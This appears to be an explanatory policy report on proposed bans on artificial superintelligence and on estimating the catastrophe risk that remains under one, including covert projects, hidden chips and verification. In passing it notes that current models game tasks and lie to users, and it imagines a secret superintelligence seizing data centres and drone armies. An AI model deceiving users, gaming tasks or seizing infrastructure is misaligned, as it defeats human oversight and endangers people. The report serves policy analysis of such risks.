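# The catastrophe risk that remains under a ban on superintelligence

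## What a ban on superintelligence forbids

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, but none has done so yet. A ban on superintelligence would make developing it illegal. Campaigners had been calling for a ban in general terms for some time, and since late 2025 researchers and legislators have also been drafting legal text. The drafts differ a good deal in which machines they cover, where they apply and how long they last.

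The term also has a looser use. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. US government documents written since then may use the phrase for any kind of AI.

### Why a prohibition and not a safety standard

Governments usually handle a hazardous technology with a safety standard, which lets a developer go ahead once it has shown that its safeguards work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), they wrote that progress past each successive capability threshold should require showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

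Advocates of a ban think that nobody can supply that demonstration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the control of advanced AI, make the fullest version of this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An AI system's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, rather than from code that developers write line by line. No one can read a system's goals off those weights or adjust them by hand to install a chosen goal. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Developers can notice these failures and try again, but a system capable of permanently disempowering humanity might allow no second attempt.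 A regulator would be no better placed than the companies, since it would have to write a standard for a problem that no one has solved.

Competition is the other half of the argument. A company or country that stops alone loses its lead while the others carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for this one because the worst outcome is extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They argue that even 10% is unacceptable, because societies strictly control risks hundreds of times less likely. Although this argument for the ban starts from a probability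 of catastrophe, the ban does not specify one.

The case for a standard depends largely on whether anyone can show a superintelligence to be safe before it exists. People who expect testing and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) to mature in time have reason to prefer a standard, while those who expect neither will see it as permission to proceed on weak evidence.

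### The 2025 Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

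Both conditions must hold before the prohibition can be lifted, so it would stay if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it. The Statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who decides that it exists. It also contains no thresholds, inspections or penalties. That is understandable in a one-sentence text meant to gather signatures, but a government could not enforce it as it stands.

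### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. It is the most detailed model available. Its first article forbids member states to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. MIRI's *Summary* compares this article to the opening of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council and aim to bring in every other country.

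The draft agreement restricts the inputs to superintelligence, chiefly computation, because inspectors cannot wait for a finished system and then test it. It measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the run uses. The agreement prohibits new runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring. Smaller runs require neither.

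These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could lawfully train a new model on the scale of either. The drafters chose low limits deliberately, because no one knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and they judged that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

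A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) to sit in a monitored facility. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, a cluster of 16, the largest that could go unmonitored, would reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and the upper limit of 10^24 in about five years.

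Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which a fixed limit on FLOP does not prevent, so the draft restricts research as well as hardware. It bars work on algorithms that advances towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification, the methods the parties use to check on one another. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce these restrictions. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrow but acknowledge that the list may grow.

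People could keep using existing AI. Chips in monitored facilities could run existing models, and the inspectors' first job would be to distinguish that use from new training. The agreement aims to stop AI from advancing well before superintelligence, before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which the drafters think might take decades.

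No government has taken up the draft, and its authors acknowledge that the political will is missing. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer their provisions as illustrations.

### The British and American bills

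National legislators took up the idea in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British Parliament on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement.

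The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare machines with human minds, so it might cover a system that is superhuman only at cyberattacks but would exclude one that is superhuman at mathematics and threatens nobody.

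Developing such a system intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. Individuals could be sentenced to up to life imprisonment, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Deploying or operating one would carry the same penalties. The ControlAI draft also covers "precursors". It would forbid work on AI that carries out AI research with material autonomy. Ministers would prescribe precautions against improving four "precursor skills": cyberattack, human manipulation, the acquisition of money and the development of high-risk technology such as weapons. Unlike the MIRI draft, it specifies no number of FLOP. Instead, ministers would designate suppliers of computing power, who would have to record their customers and report their capacity. The draft has no expiry clause, so the ban would stand until Parliament repealed it.

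The British government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it, though ministers were reportedly exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 members of the two Houses asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to change course (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill is a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. Its second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

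In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The sponsors have circulated two definitions of superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains". The summary's definition would include a system that only matches people at many tasks, which is closer to what researchers call artificial general intelligence, while the press release's definition requires AI to surpass them. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity,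 whatever its general level. Judging by The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill uses the press release's narrower wording.

The American bill combines a prohibition with a safety standard. The prohibition on superintelligence is permanent in that lifting it would take a new act of Congress, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill also pauses work on less capable systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules. After that, developers could deploy advanced systems with federal approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

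Both versions were still in committee in early November. The elections that month gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and add that the shape of any AI legislation remains unclear. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the new one. They would also face a president who told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", and the Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. On the Senate floor on 2 December, Sanders was still asking for the pause and the ban.

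### Zero tolerance by conduct

These prohibitions name a forbidden activity and set no acceptable probability of harm, an approach that can be called zero tolerance by conduct. Under ControlAI's draft, a British laboratory that deliberately built a superintelligence would commit an offence even if it could prove that the chance of disaster was one in a million. The draft expressly rules out the defences that the work was meant to bring benefits and that the laboratory was following a voluntary code for limiting the risk. Probability does matter to the separate offence of recklessness, which requires a "substantial risk" that someone's work could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. But this is the risk of a superintelligence being built, so a defendant gets no credit for precautions that only manage the dangers of a finished one. The two conditions in the 2025 Statement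 do take safety into account, but only in deciding when to lift the prohibition.

### Forbidding and ensuring

Even when a law allows no exceptions, people can break it or lawfully do the same thing somewhere else. The British draft applies only to activities of which a substantial part takes place in the United Kingdom. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, acknowledges this limit. In remarks carried by Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, he said that a national law does not solve the problem of superintelligence being developed in another country, and that only international agreements can. Both bills would commit their governments to seeking such an agreement.

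A treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe without eliminating it, and the drafters have allowed for this. ControlAI's draft asks for international verification that gives "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance", rather than certainty. It also obliges ministers to prepare and rehearse plans in case someone, in Britain or abroad, develops a superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. According to MIRI, the agreement's preamble states its purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction "stably and verifiably". The residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains after that reduction.

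## What residual risk means and how to calculate it

The term residual risk comes from risk management. IADC's *Residual Risk*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, quotes the usual definition from an international standard, "risk remaining after risk treatment". This can include risk that nobody has identified. The EU's AI Act applies the idea to products. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the residual risk of a high-risk AI system must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

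Here the treatment is the ban. Its residual risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe by a stated date, given the ban:

R(T) = P(catastrophe within T years | ban)

The vertical bar means "given that". Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still assign different values to R, because the expression leaves four choices open.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

Suppose a terrorist group uses a lawful model, well below superintelligence, to design a pathogen that kills fifty million people. The attack counts toward the residual risk if that risk includes every catastrophe caused by AI, but not if it includes only those caused by superintelligence.

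Scher and colleagues list biological weapons, AI-driven wars and extreme concentrations of power among the large-scale risks of advanced AI. They think humanity could probably survive these, so their agreement mainly targets AI that permanently disempowers people. They think a halt would reduce the other risks too, but it would leave existing models in use. For legal purposes, their draft counts any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity as superintelligence. If a model thought to be safe and lawful did destroy humanity, it would therefore count as a superintelligence, which means that lesser AI cannot cause extinction by definition. The narrow count, which covers only superintelligence, is enough to judge whether the ban achieves its own aim. A government that wants to know what dangers it would still face needs the broad count, which includes catastrophes caused by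 other AI.

The time horizon matters just as much. A secret project that takes 25 years to succeed adds nothing to the risk over 20 years but may account for most of the risk over 30. Since the MIRI drafters expect that their halt might last decades, a five-year figure would understate the risk.

The period a risk estimate covers can also extend beyond the end of the restrictions. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2040*. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, but development continues and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In an interview, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). That figure does not measure the risk under a ban, because Plan A ends with people building superintelligence, which a ban forbids.

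### A ban adopted or a ban obeyed

Residual risk depends on whether we assume only that states adopt the ban, that it also stays in force, or that every member also obeys it. If a great power withdraws in the agreement's twelfth year, builds a superintelligence two years later and loses control of it, the catastrophe counts under the first assumption but not the second, because the ban had lapsed for that country. Assuming that every member obeys also excludes secret cheating. This leaves out much of what could go wrong, and can make almost any ban look safe.

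These conditions don't cover the chance that governments will adopt the ban, which the Plan A team estimates separately. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, and the 15% chance of catastrophe applies only if it does.

Residual risk also depends on what sort of governments adopt the ban. Scher and colleagues believe that a "very ASI-concerned" coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress other developers. Their confidence therefore applies to a world whose leaders are already frightened. If governments signed the same text to placate voters and then underfunded the inspectors, the residual risk would be higher. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows how far such conditions can move an estimate. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the first plan and 75%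 under the last, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

### Harm from enforcing the ban

Suppose that the coalition bombs a data centre in a country that is outside the agreement and has a nuclear-armed ally, and the strike starts a nuclear war. No AI system did the killing, but the strike would not have happened without the ban. This scenario is plausible. In the MIRI draft, enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a non-signatory creating a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, and say that states must treat it accordingly.

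A war caused by enforcing the ban falls outside residual risk as defined above, because it is not an AI catastrophe. The decision should still take it into account, and the clearest way is to estimate the harm from enforcement separately and present it beside the residual risk. Combining the two into one figure would hide a trade-off, since more aggressive enforcement might lower the risk from AI while raising the risk of war.

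### The four routes and how they overlap

An AI catastrophe could still happen by four routes:

- **Covert projects.** A state that has joined the ban builds superintelligence in secret.
- **Non-signatory states.** A state that never joined builds it.
- **Collapse of the agreement.** Members withdraw or stop enforcing the rules, and development resumes.
- **Permitted work.** Research, training or use that the ban leaves lawful produces a dangerous capability.

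Scher and colleagues name the first two routes as threats to the agreement they propose, and say it is hard to predict how well its safeguards would work. There may also be a fifth route that nobody has thought of. The glossary's definition of residual risk includes such unidentified risks.

Adding up the risks from each route gives only an upper limit on the total risk, because the sum counts twice any future in which two routes would both have led to disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over 30 years. The sum is 40%. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 - 0.9^4, or about 34%. If either all four routes or none would lead to catastrophe, it would be 10%.

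One route to catastrophe can also lead to another. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If suspicion of cheating broke up the agreement and the race that followed ended in catastrophe, one analyst might attribute the catastrophe to covert projects and another to the agreement's collapse. Adding their estimates would count it twice. A rule that assigns each catastrophe to a single route, such as the one by which the ban first failed, makes the categories exclusive, so the estimates can be added.

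That rule does not account for shared causes. Algorithmic progress is probably the most important of these. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued under a ban, covert projects and non-signatory states could manage with fewer chips, lawful training runs would produce more capable models, and states that quit the agreement could move faster.

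In a second invented example, suppose algorithms are equally likely to improve slowly, so that each of the four routes carries a 2% risk, or quickly, so that each carries 18%. The average for each route is still 10%. If the routes are otherwise independent, the overall risk is about 8% in the slow case and 55% in the fast one. The average of those is 31%, close to the 34% from before, but the risk in either case is far from that average. Most of the danger depends on how fast algorithms improve, and a policy that slowed that improvement would lower all four risks at once.

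### The annual formula

Over a long horizon it helps to think in years. Let h be the probability of catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through a year is 1 - h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times. The risk over the whole period is what is left:

R(T) = 1 - (1 - h)^T

| Annual risk (h) | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
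|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | just under 1% | 1.7% |

A risk of 1% a year becomes roughly one chance in four over 30 years. To keep the 30-year total under 1%, a ban would have to hold the annual risk to about 1 in 3,000.

Some proposals cap risk per month rather than per year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies an example cap from the AI Futures Project that allows each company a 1% existential risk per month. Gan adds up the monthly rates to get a cumulative hazard, H, and converts it into a probability with 1 - e^(-H), the continuous version of the annual formula. Twelve months at 1% give H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%, more than ten times the annual risk under a cap of 1% a year.

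### Why the annual risk would not stay constant

The formula assumes the same h every year, which is unrealistic. When h changes, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each year. If h starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, the risk over 30 years is about 27%, compared with 3% if h stays constant. Roughly half of the accumulated hazard falls in the last five years, so a ban that performed well in its first decade could still leave a high risk over 30 years.

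Algorithmic progress and a growing stock of chips both raise h. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals, one six months behind the other. Both agree to stop advancing, but their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months, so the leader has much less time to notice and respond. In the model's central example, a voluntary agreement can therefore hold only until month 18.9. A ban that let chip production continue would face the same problem, even if every new chip were in an inspected building.

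More chips also make it worse if a deal breaks down. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo warns that if a deal failed after some years, developers could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. Researchers call this a compute overhang. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal fails.

Other factors lower h. Inspectors would get better at finding hidden chips over time, so a secret project might be less likely to escape them. Safety research could also continue under a ban. In Gan's model of agreements, one year of it at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments. As Gan points out in the paper on risk ceilings, nobody has measured how much protection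 safety research provides. The research would also help only if a secret project used it, and a team racing to finish before inspectors arrived might not.

Even if everyone obeyed the ban, h would not fall to zero. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues for as long as people run existing systems.

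### What kind of number this is

Any value for residual risk is a judgment, though models can inform it. Nobody has built a superintelligence and no country has banned one, so we have no record of past cases like the one insurers use to estimate the chance of a house fire.

Some inputs to the calculation are easier to test than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, partly from chip companies' customer records. Investigators could test that figure by trying to find the chips. The chance that a secret team would build superintelligence with the remaining 1.5% is much harder to test because it depends on discoveries no one has made. *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement to *AI 2040*, describes the team's modelling of covert projects as a current best guess.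 It adds that many team members had different intuitions and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

Models can make such judgments look more exact than they are. Gan's date of month 18.9 follows correctly from the assumptions, but Gan stresses that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk. Halving the assumed cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The model is better evidence that delay can weaken an agreement than of when an agreement would fail.

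Experience under a ban would narrow the estimate of h only slowly. Someone who thinks h is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year should still give the 2% figure about a one-in-three chance after 30 years without a catastrophe. If the absence of a catastrophe were the only evidence, it would take about 9,000 years to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 1 in 3,000.

All of this makes the number uncertain, but it doesn't show that no number applies. A forecaster who puts the residual risk over 30 years between 2% and 30% is unsure of the answer but thinks there is one. Some statisticians would object that probability makes sense only for events that repeat, like coin tosses. Anyone who rejects residual risk on those grounds must also reject the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues use to argue for a ban, because that figure isn't based on a frequency either.

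A better reason to refuse a number is that the question may be badly posed. "The risk under a ban" has no numerical value until someone specifies the catastrophe, the date and the condition. Once they have, the event will either happen or not, and even a wide range can be informative. The forecaster's range of 2% to 30% is too wide to plan around, but all of it is above 1%, so it implies that the ban would miss the standard of 1 in 3,000 a year.

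## Covert projects in states that have joined

A government could sign the ban and keep developing superintelligence in secret. MIRI considers this a common objection to its draft agreement, and a member of the team behind the draft has answered it at length. The residual risk from covert projects is the product of three probabilities: that some member state starts one, that the project succeeds before anyone finds and stops it, and that its success ends in catastrophe. The published estimates mostly concern the chance of success.

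### What a secret project needs

A secret project needs AI chips, electricity to run them, people who can train advanced models, and algorithms. Inspectors would concentrate on the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, because frontier systems require it and will probably need more as their abilities broaden.

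New chips are the easiest to control because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. The MIRI author suggests putting cameras in the factories and having inspectors count components at successive stages, so that nobody can write off good chips as defective and take them away. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this, though the author thinks monitoring production is still feasible.

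Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Inspectors could look for them using suppliers' records, satellite images, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. Inspectors would also have to check what those chips were doing. The crudest check is to switch the chips off and confirm that they draw no power. Hardware that classifies a chip's work while it runs would be more convenient, but the MIRI author expects a secure version to take years.

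Electricity use reveals large sites more readily than small ones. Nvidia lists the H100's maximum power draw as 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts and 500,000 need about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. The larger figure is roughly what 290,000 average American homes use.

The researchers who could staff a covert project are few enough to monitor, at least for now. MIRI's draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. The author guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. The coalition could place auditors inside former AI laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Monitoring researchers would work less well once AI systems could do the research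 themselves, which is one of the author's main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

Algorithms are the hardest of the four to monitor, and MIRI has not yet precisely defined the research it would forbid.

Governments might also refuse to admit inspectors to the places where a secret project would be easiest to hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify AI agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Military computing would probably meet similar resistance. The MIRI author replies that leaders who feared extinction would accept invasive inspections and demand them of others, under threat of having their AI infrastructure destroyed. The author calls this "verification at gunpoint". Inspectors would have less access if leaders were not as afraid.

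### How many chips would escape monitoring

The MIRI author expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. Nobody knows how many they would miss, but the author guesses the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. Some would be chips that their owners hid before the agreement took effect. Others might be gaming processors bought in bulk and adapted, although inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that.

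The author expects the number to fall over time as chips break and inspectors keep looking. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* adds that hiding chips might come to seem more outrageous, new officials might change their minds or leak, and owners might sell their chips to a buy-back programme.

How fast chips would wear out is uncertain. Another commenter on *AI 2040* believes that most fail after about five years of use, while the MIRI author knows of no good estimate. If half of the hidden chips failed every five years, 125,000 out of 500,000 would still work after ten years and about 31,000 after twenty. At that rate, failures alone would take 28 years to bring the top of MIRI's range down to the bottom. Chips in storage would presumably last longer.

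### What the hidden chips could do

At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The research group Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run, as of September 2025, was 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing that total by the combined speed of the hidden chips gives the time they would need to match it:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach MIRI's 10^24 limit | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
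|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days |

MIRI's guess therefore ranges from an impractical project to a practical one. Four years is very long for a single training run, and if half the chips failed every five years and the project could not replace them, the run would take nearly six years. With 500,000 chips, a team could finish in a month, find out what went wrong and try again. Even 10,000 chips could exceed the agreement's training limit in three days, so the limit would restrain only projects whose chips the inspectors had found.

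A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not itself produce superintelligence, since a company has already trained a model at about that scale without producing one. The covert team would have to go well beyond the 2025 frontier, which would take many experiments, failed runs and further training. The team would also need better algorithms, more computation or both. If its algorithms became three times as efficient, the four-year run would take about 16 months.

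### What chip smuggling suggests about leakage

The closest real test of how many chips can go missing is the smuggling of advanced American AI chips into China despite US export restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the estimates range from 1% to 40%. Its evidence includes a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million.

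Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's total computing power and more than the top of MIRI's guess. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations.

Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At the H100's 2025 price of around $31,000, that would buy roughly 430 chips. C4ADS traced particular routes and did not try to count every shipment, so the larger estimates could still be right. But its small total suggests that inspectors relying on trade records would find few of the missing chips.

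Leakage under a ban could be much lower than it is now, because current enforcement is weak. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, criticised US Commerce Department guidance that let firms keep using restricted equipment they had bought without a licence (FDD 2026). The guidance also did not require chipmakers to check whether their orders were going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. MIRI's coalition would presumably close both gaps.

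The smugglers were also hiding chips from American officials, which is easier than hiding them from inspectors inside China. Many of the chips probably sit in ordinary data centres that inspectors could visit. But a government could use its intelligence services to protect a covert project, whereas smugglers rely mostly on shell companies and false labels. The smuggling estimates make it plausible that hundreds of thousands of chips would be missing from the records on the day a ban began. They are much weaker evidence about how many would still be hidden after several years of inspections.

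### The AI 2040 estimate

*AI 2040* includes a branch in which China joins Plan A and then starts a covert project to build top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI falls short of superintelligence but could speed up the research needed to build it. The AI Futures Project has defined artificial general intelligence in the same words. One reader objected that "virtually" leaves the threshold unclear, because the last few tasks might be much harder than the rest.

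The team's best guess is that a project of this kind has around a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. According to a passage from the scenario, quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, the chance of success is "less than 10%" and cheating would not be worth it.

The low estimate depends mainly on a shortage of chips. In the Chinese branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total goes into AI research and development, so the project has about 1/200 of the computing power that everyone else had been using for it. When a reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one, the team replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project would have far less of it.

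The project might have more chips than that. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the team's supplement on covert projects. The estimate is for a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal, with the United States carrying out Plan A competently. The effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the branch. The team notes that this figure does not yet allow for detection. If the project kept all of those chips, it could complete the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

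Even very good verification would leave many chips unaccounted for. A commenter on *AI 2040* quotes the plan as aiming for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing power. If they verified exactly 99.9% of 200 million chips, 200,000 would remain unverified.

The 10% is also conditional on somebody starting such a project, so it is not an estimate of the residual risk from covert projects. If the chance of somebody starting one were 50%, the probability that a covert project reached TED-AI undetected by 2040 would be 5%. The probability of catastrophe would be lower still if some of the projects that reached TED-AI did not cause one.

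### How a ban would change the estimate

A ban would probably make it harder for a covert project to reach TED-AI by 2040 than Plan A would, since Plan A is a slowdown in which research continues in the open. Under Plan A, AI companies must publish their algorithms, so covert projects can read them too. The team accepts this and tries to make progress depend on computing power, because a covert project cannot copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm. A ban that stopped the research would leave covert projects much less to copy. They would also have no lawful expert-level models to steal or misuse, whereas Plan A allows such models.

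An early ban would help further. The team expects covert projects to be much more worrying if a deal starts after AI has begun to speed up AI research. The world would also have fewer chips early on. If it had 20 million H100-equivalents, the supplement's shares of 0.1% to 1.4% would be 20,000 to 280,000, which is within MIRI's range.

But a covert project that succeeded under a ban might be more dangerous than one that succeeded under Plan A, where it would have to overtake lawful projects that had far more computing power, and its rivals would have advanced AI of their own. In a discussion of a plan to dismantle the chip industry, a member of the AI Futures Project imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips in 2040. Its algorithms have become perhaps ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030, and it is a few years from fully automating AI research, while the rest of the world has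 made no progress on AI. The member thinks it isn't obvious whether such a shutdown would make covert projects more or less dangerous overall.

The commenter who proposed the shutdown replies that a secret superintelligence would have less to take over. Under Plan A, it could try to seize existing large data centres, robots and drone armies. Under the shutdown, it would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. The commenter concedes that this reply fails if a superintelligence could invent something decisive without a visible industrial build-up.

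Under a ban, states would also lack some of the technology that makes cheating hard in *AI 2040*. In that scenario, reliable lie detectors and better AI auditing have made everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. A member of the *AI 2040* team thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that AI at the level of top experts would produce such lie detectors. If a ban stopped AI well below that level, states could not count on having them.

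The estimate also stops at 2040, and a ban might have to last for decades after that. So although a ban probably lowers the 10%, it may not lower the total risk from covert projects over 30 or 50 years.

### Objections to the model

The whole estimate would be too low if computing power mattered less than the team thinks. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If so, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run the equivalent of at least 1.5 million brains, and a covert project would already have enough hardware if it found the right algorithm. The team replies that such breakthroughs have been rare. People have long tried and failed to build AI that works like the brain, which suggests that it is hard. This track record is a reason to give the breakthrough a low probability, but it is a weaker guide for a ban lasting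 several decades than for the ten years to 2040.

Other critics think the team underestimates how attractive cheating would be. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain from joining and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down. The reader therefore thinks the chance that China would join and cheat is much higher than 10%. The team's 10% figure, however, is the chance that such a project succeeds. A stronger motive makes an attempt more likely but does not by itself give the project more chips or better hiding places. Failure would also hurt China if the coalition found the project and responded with sanctions or force.

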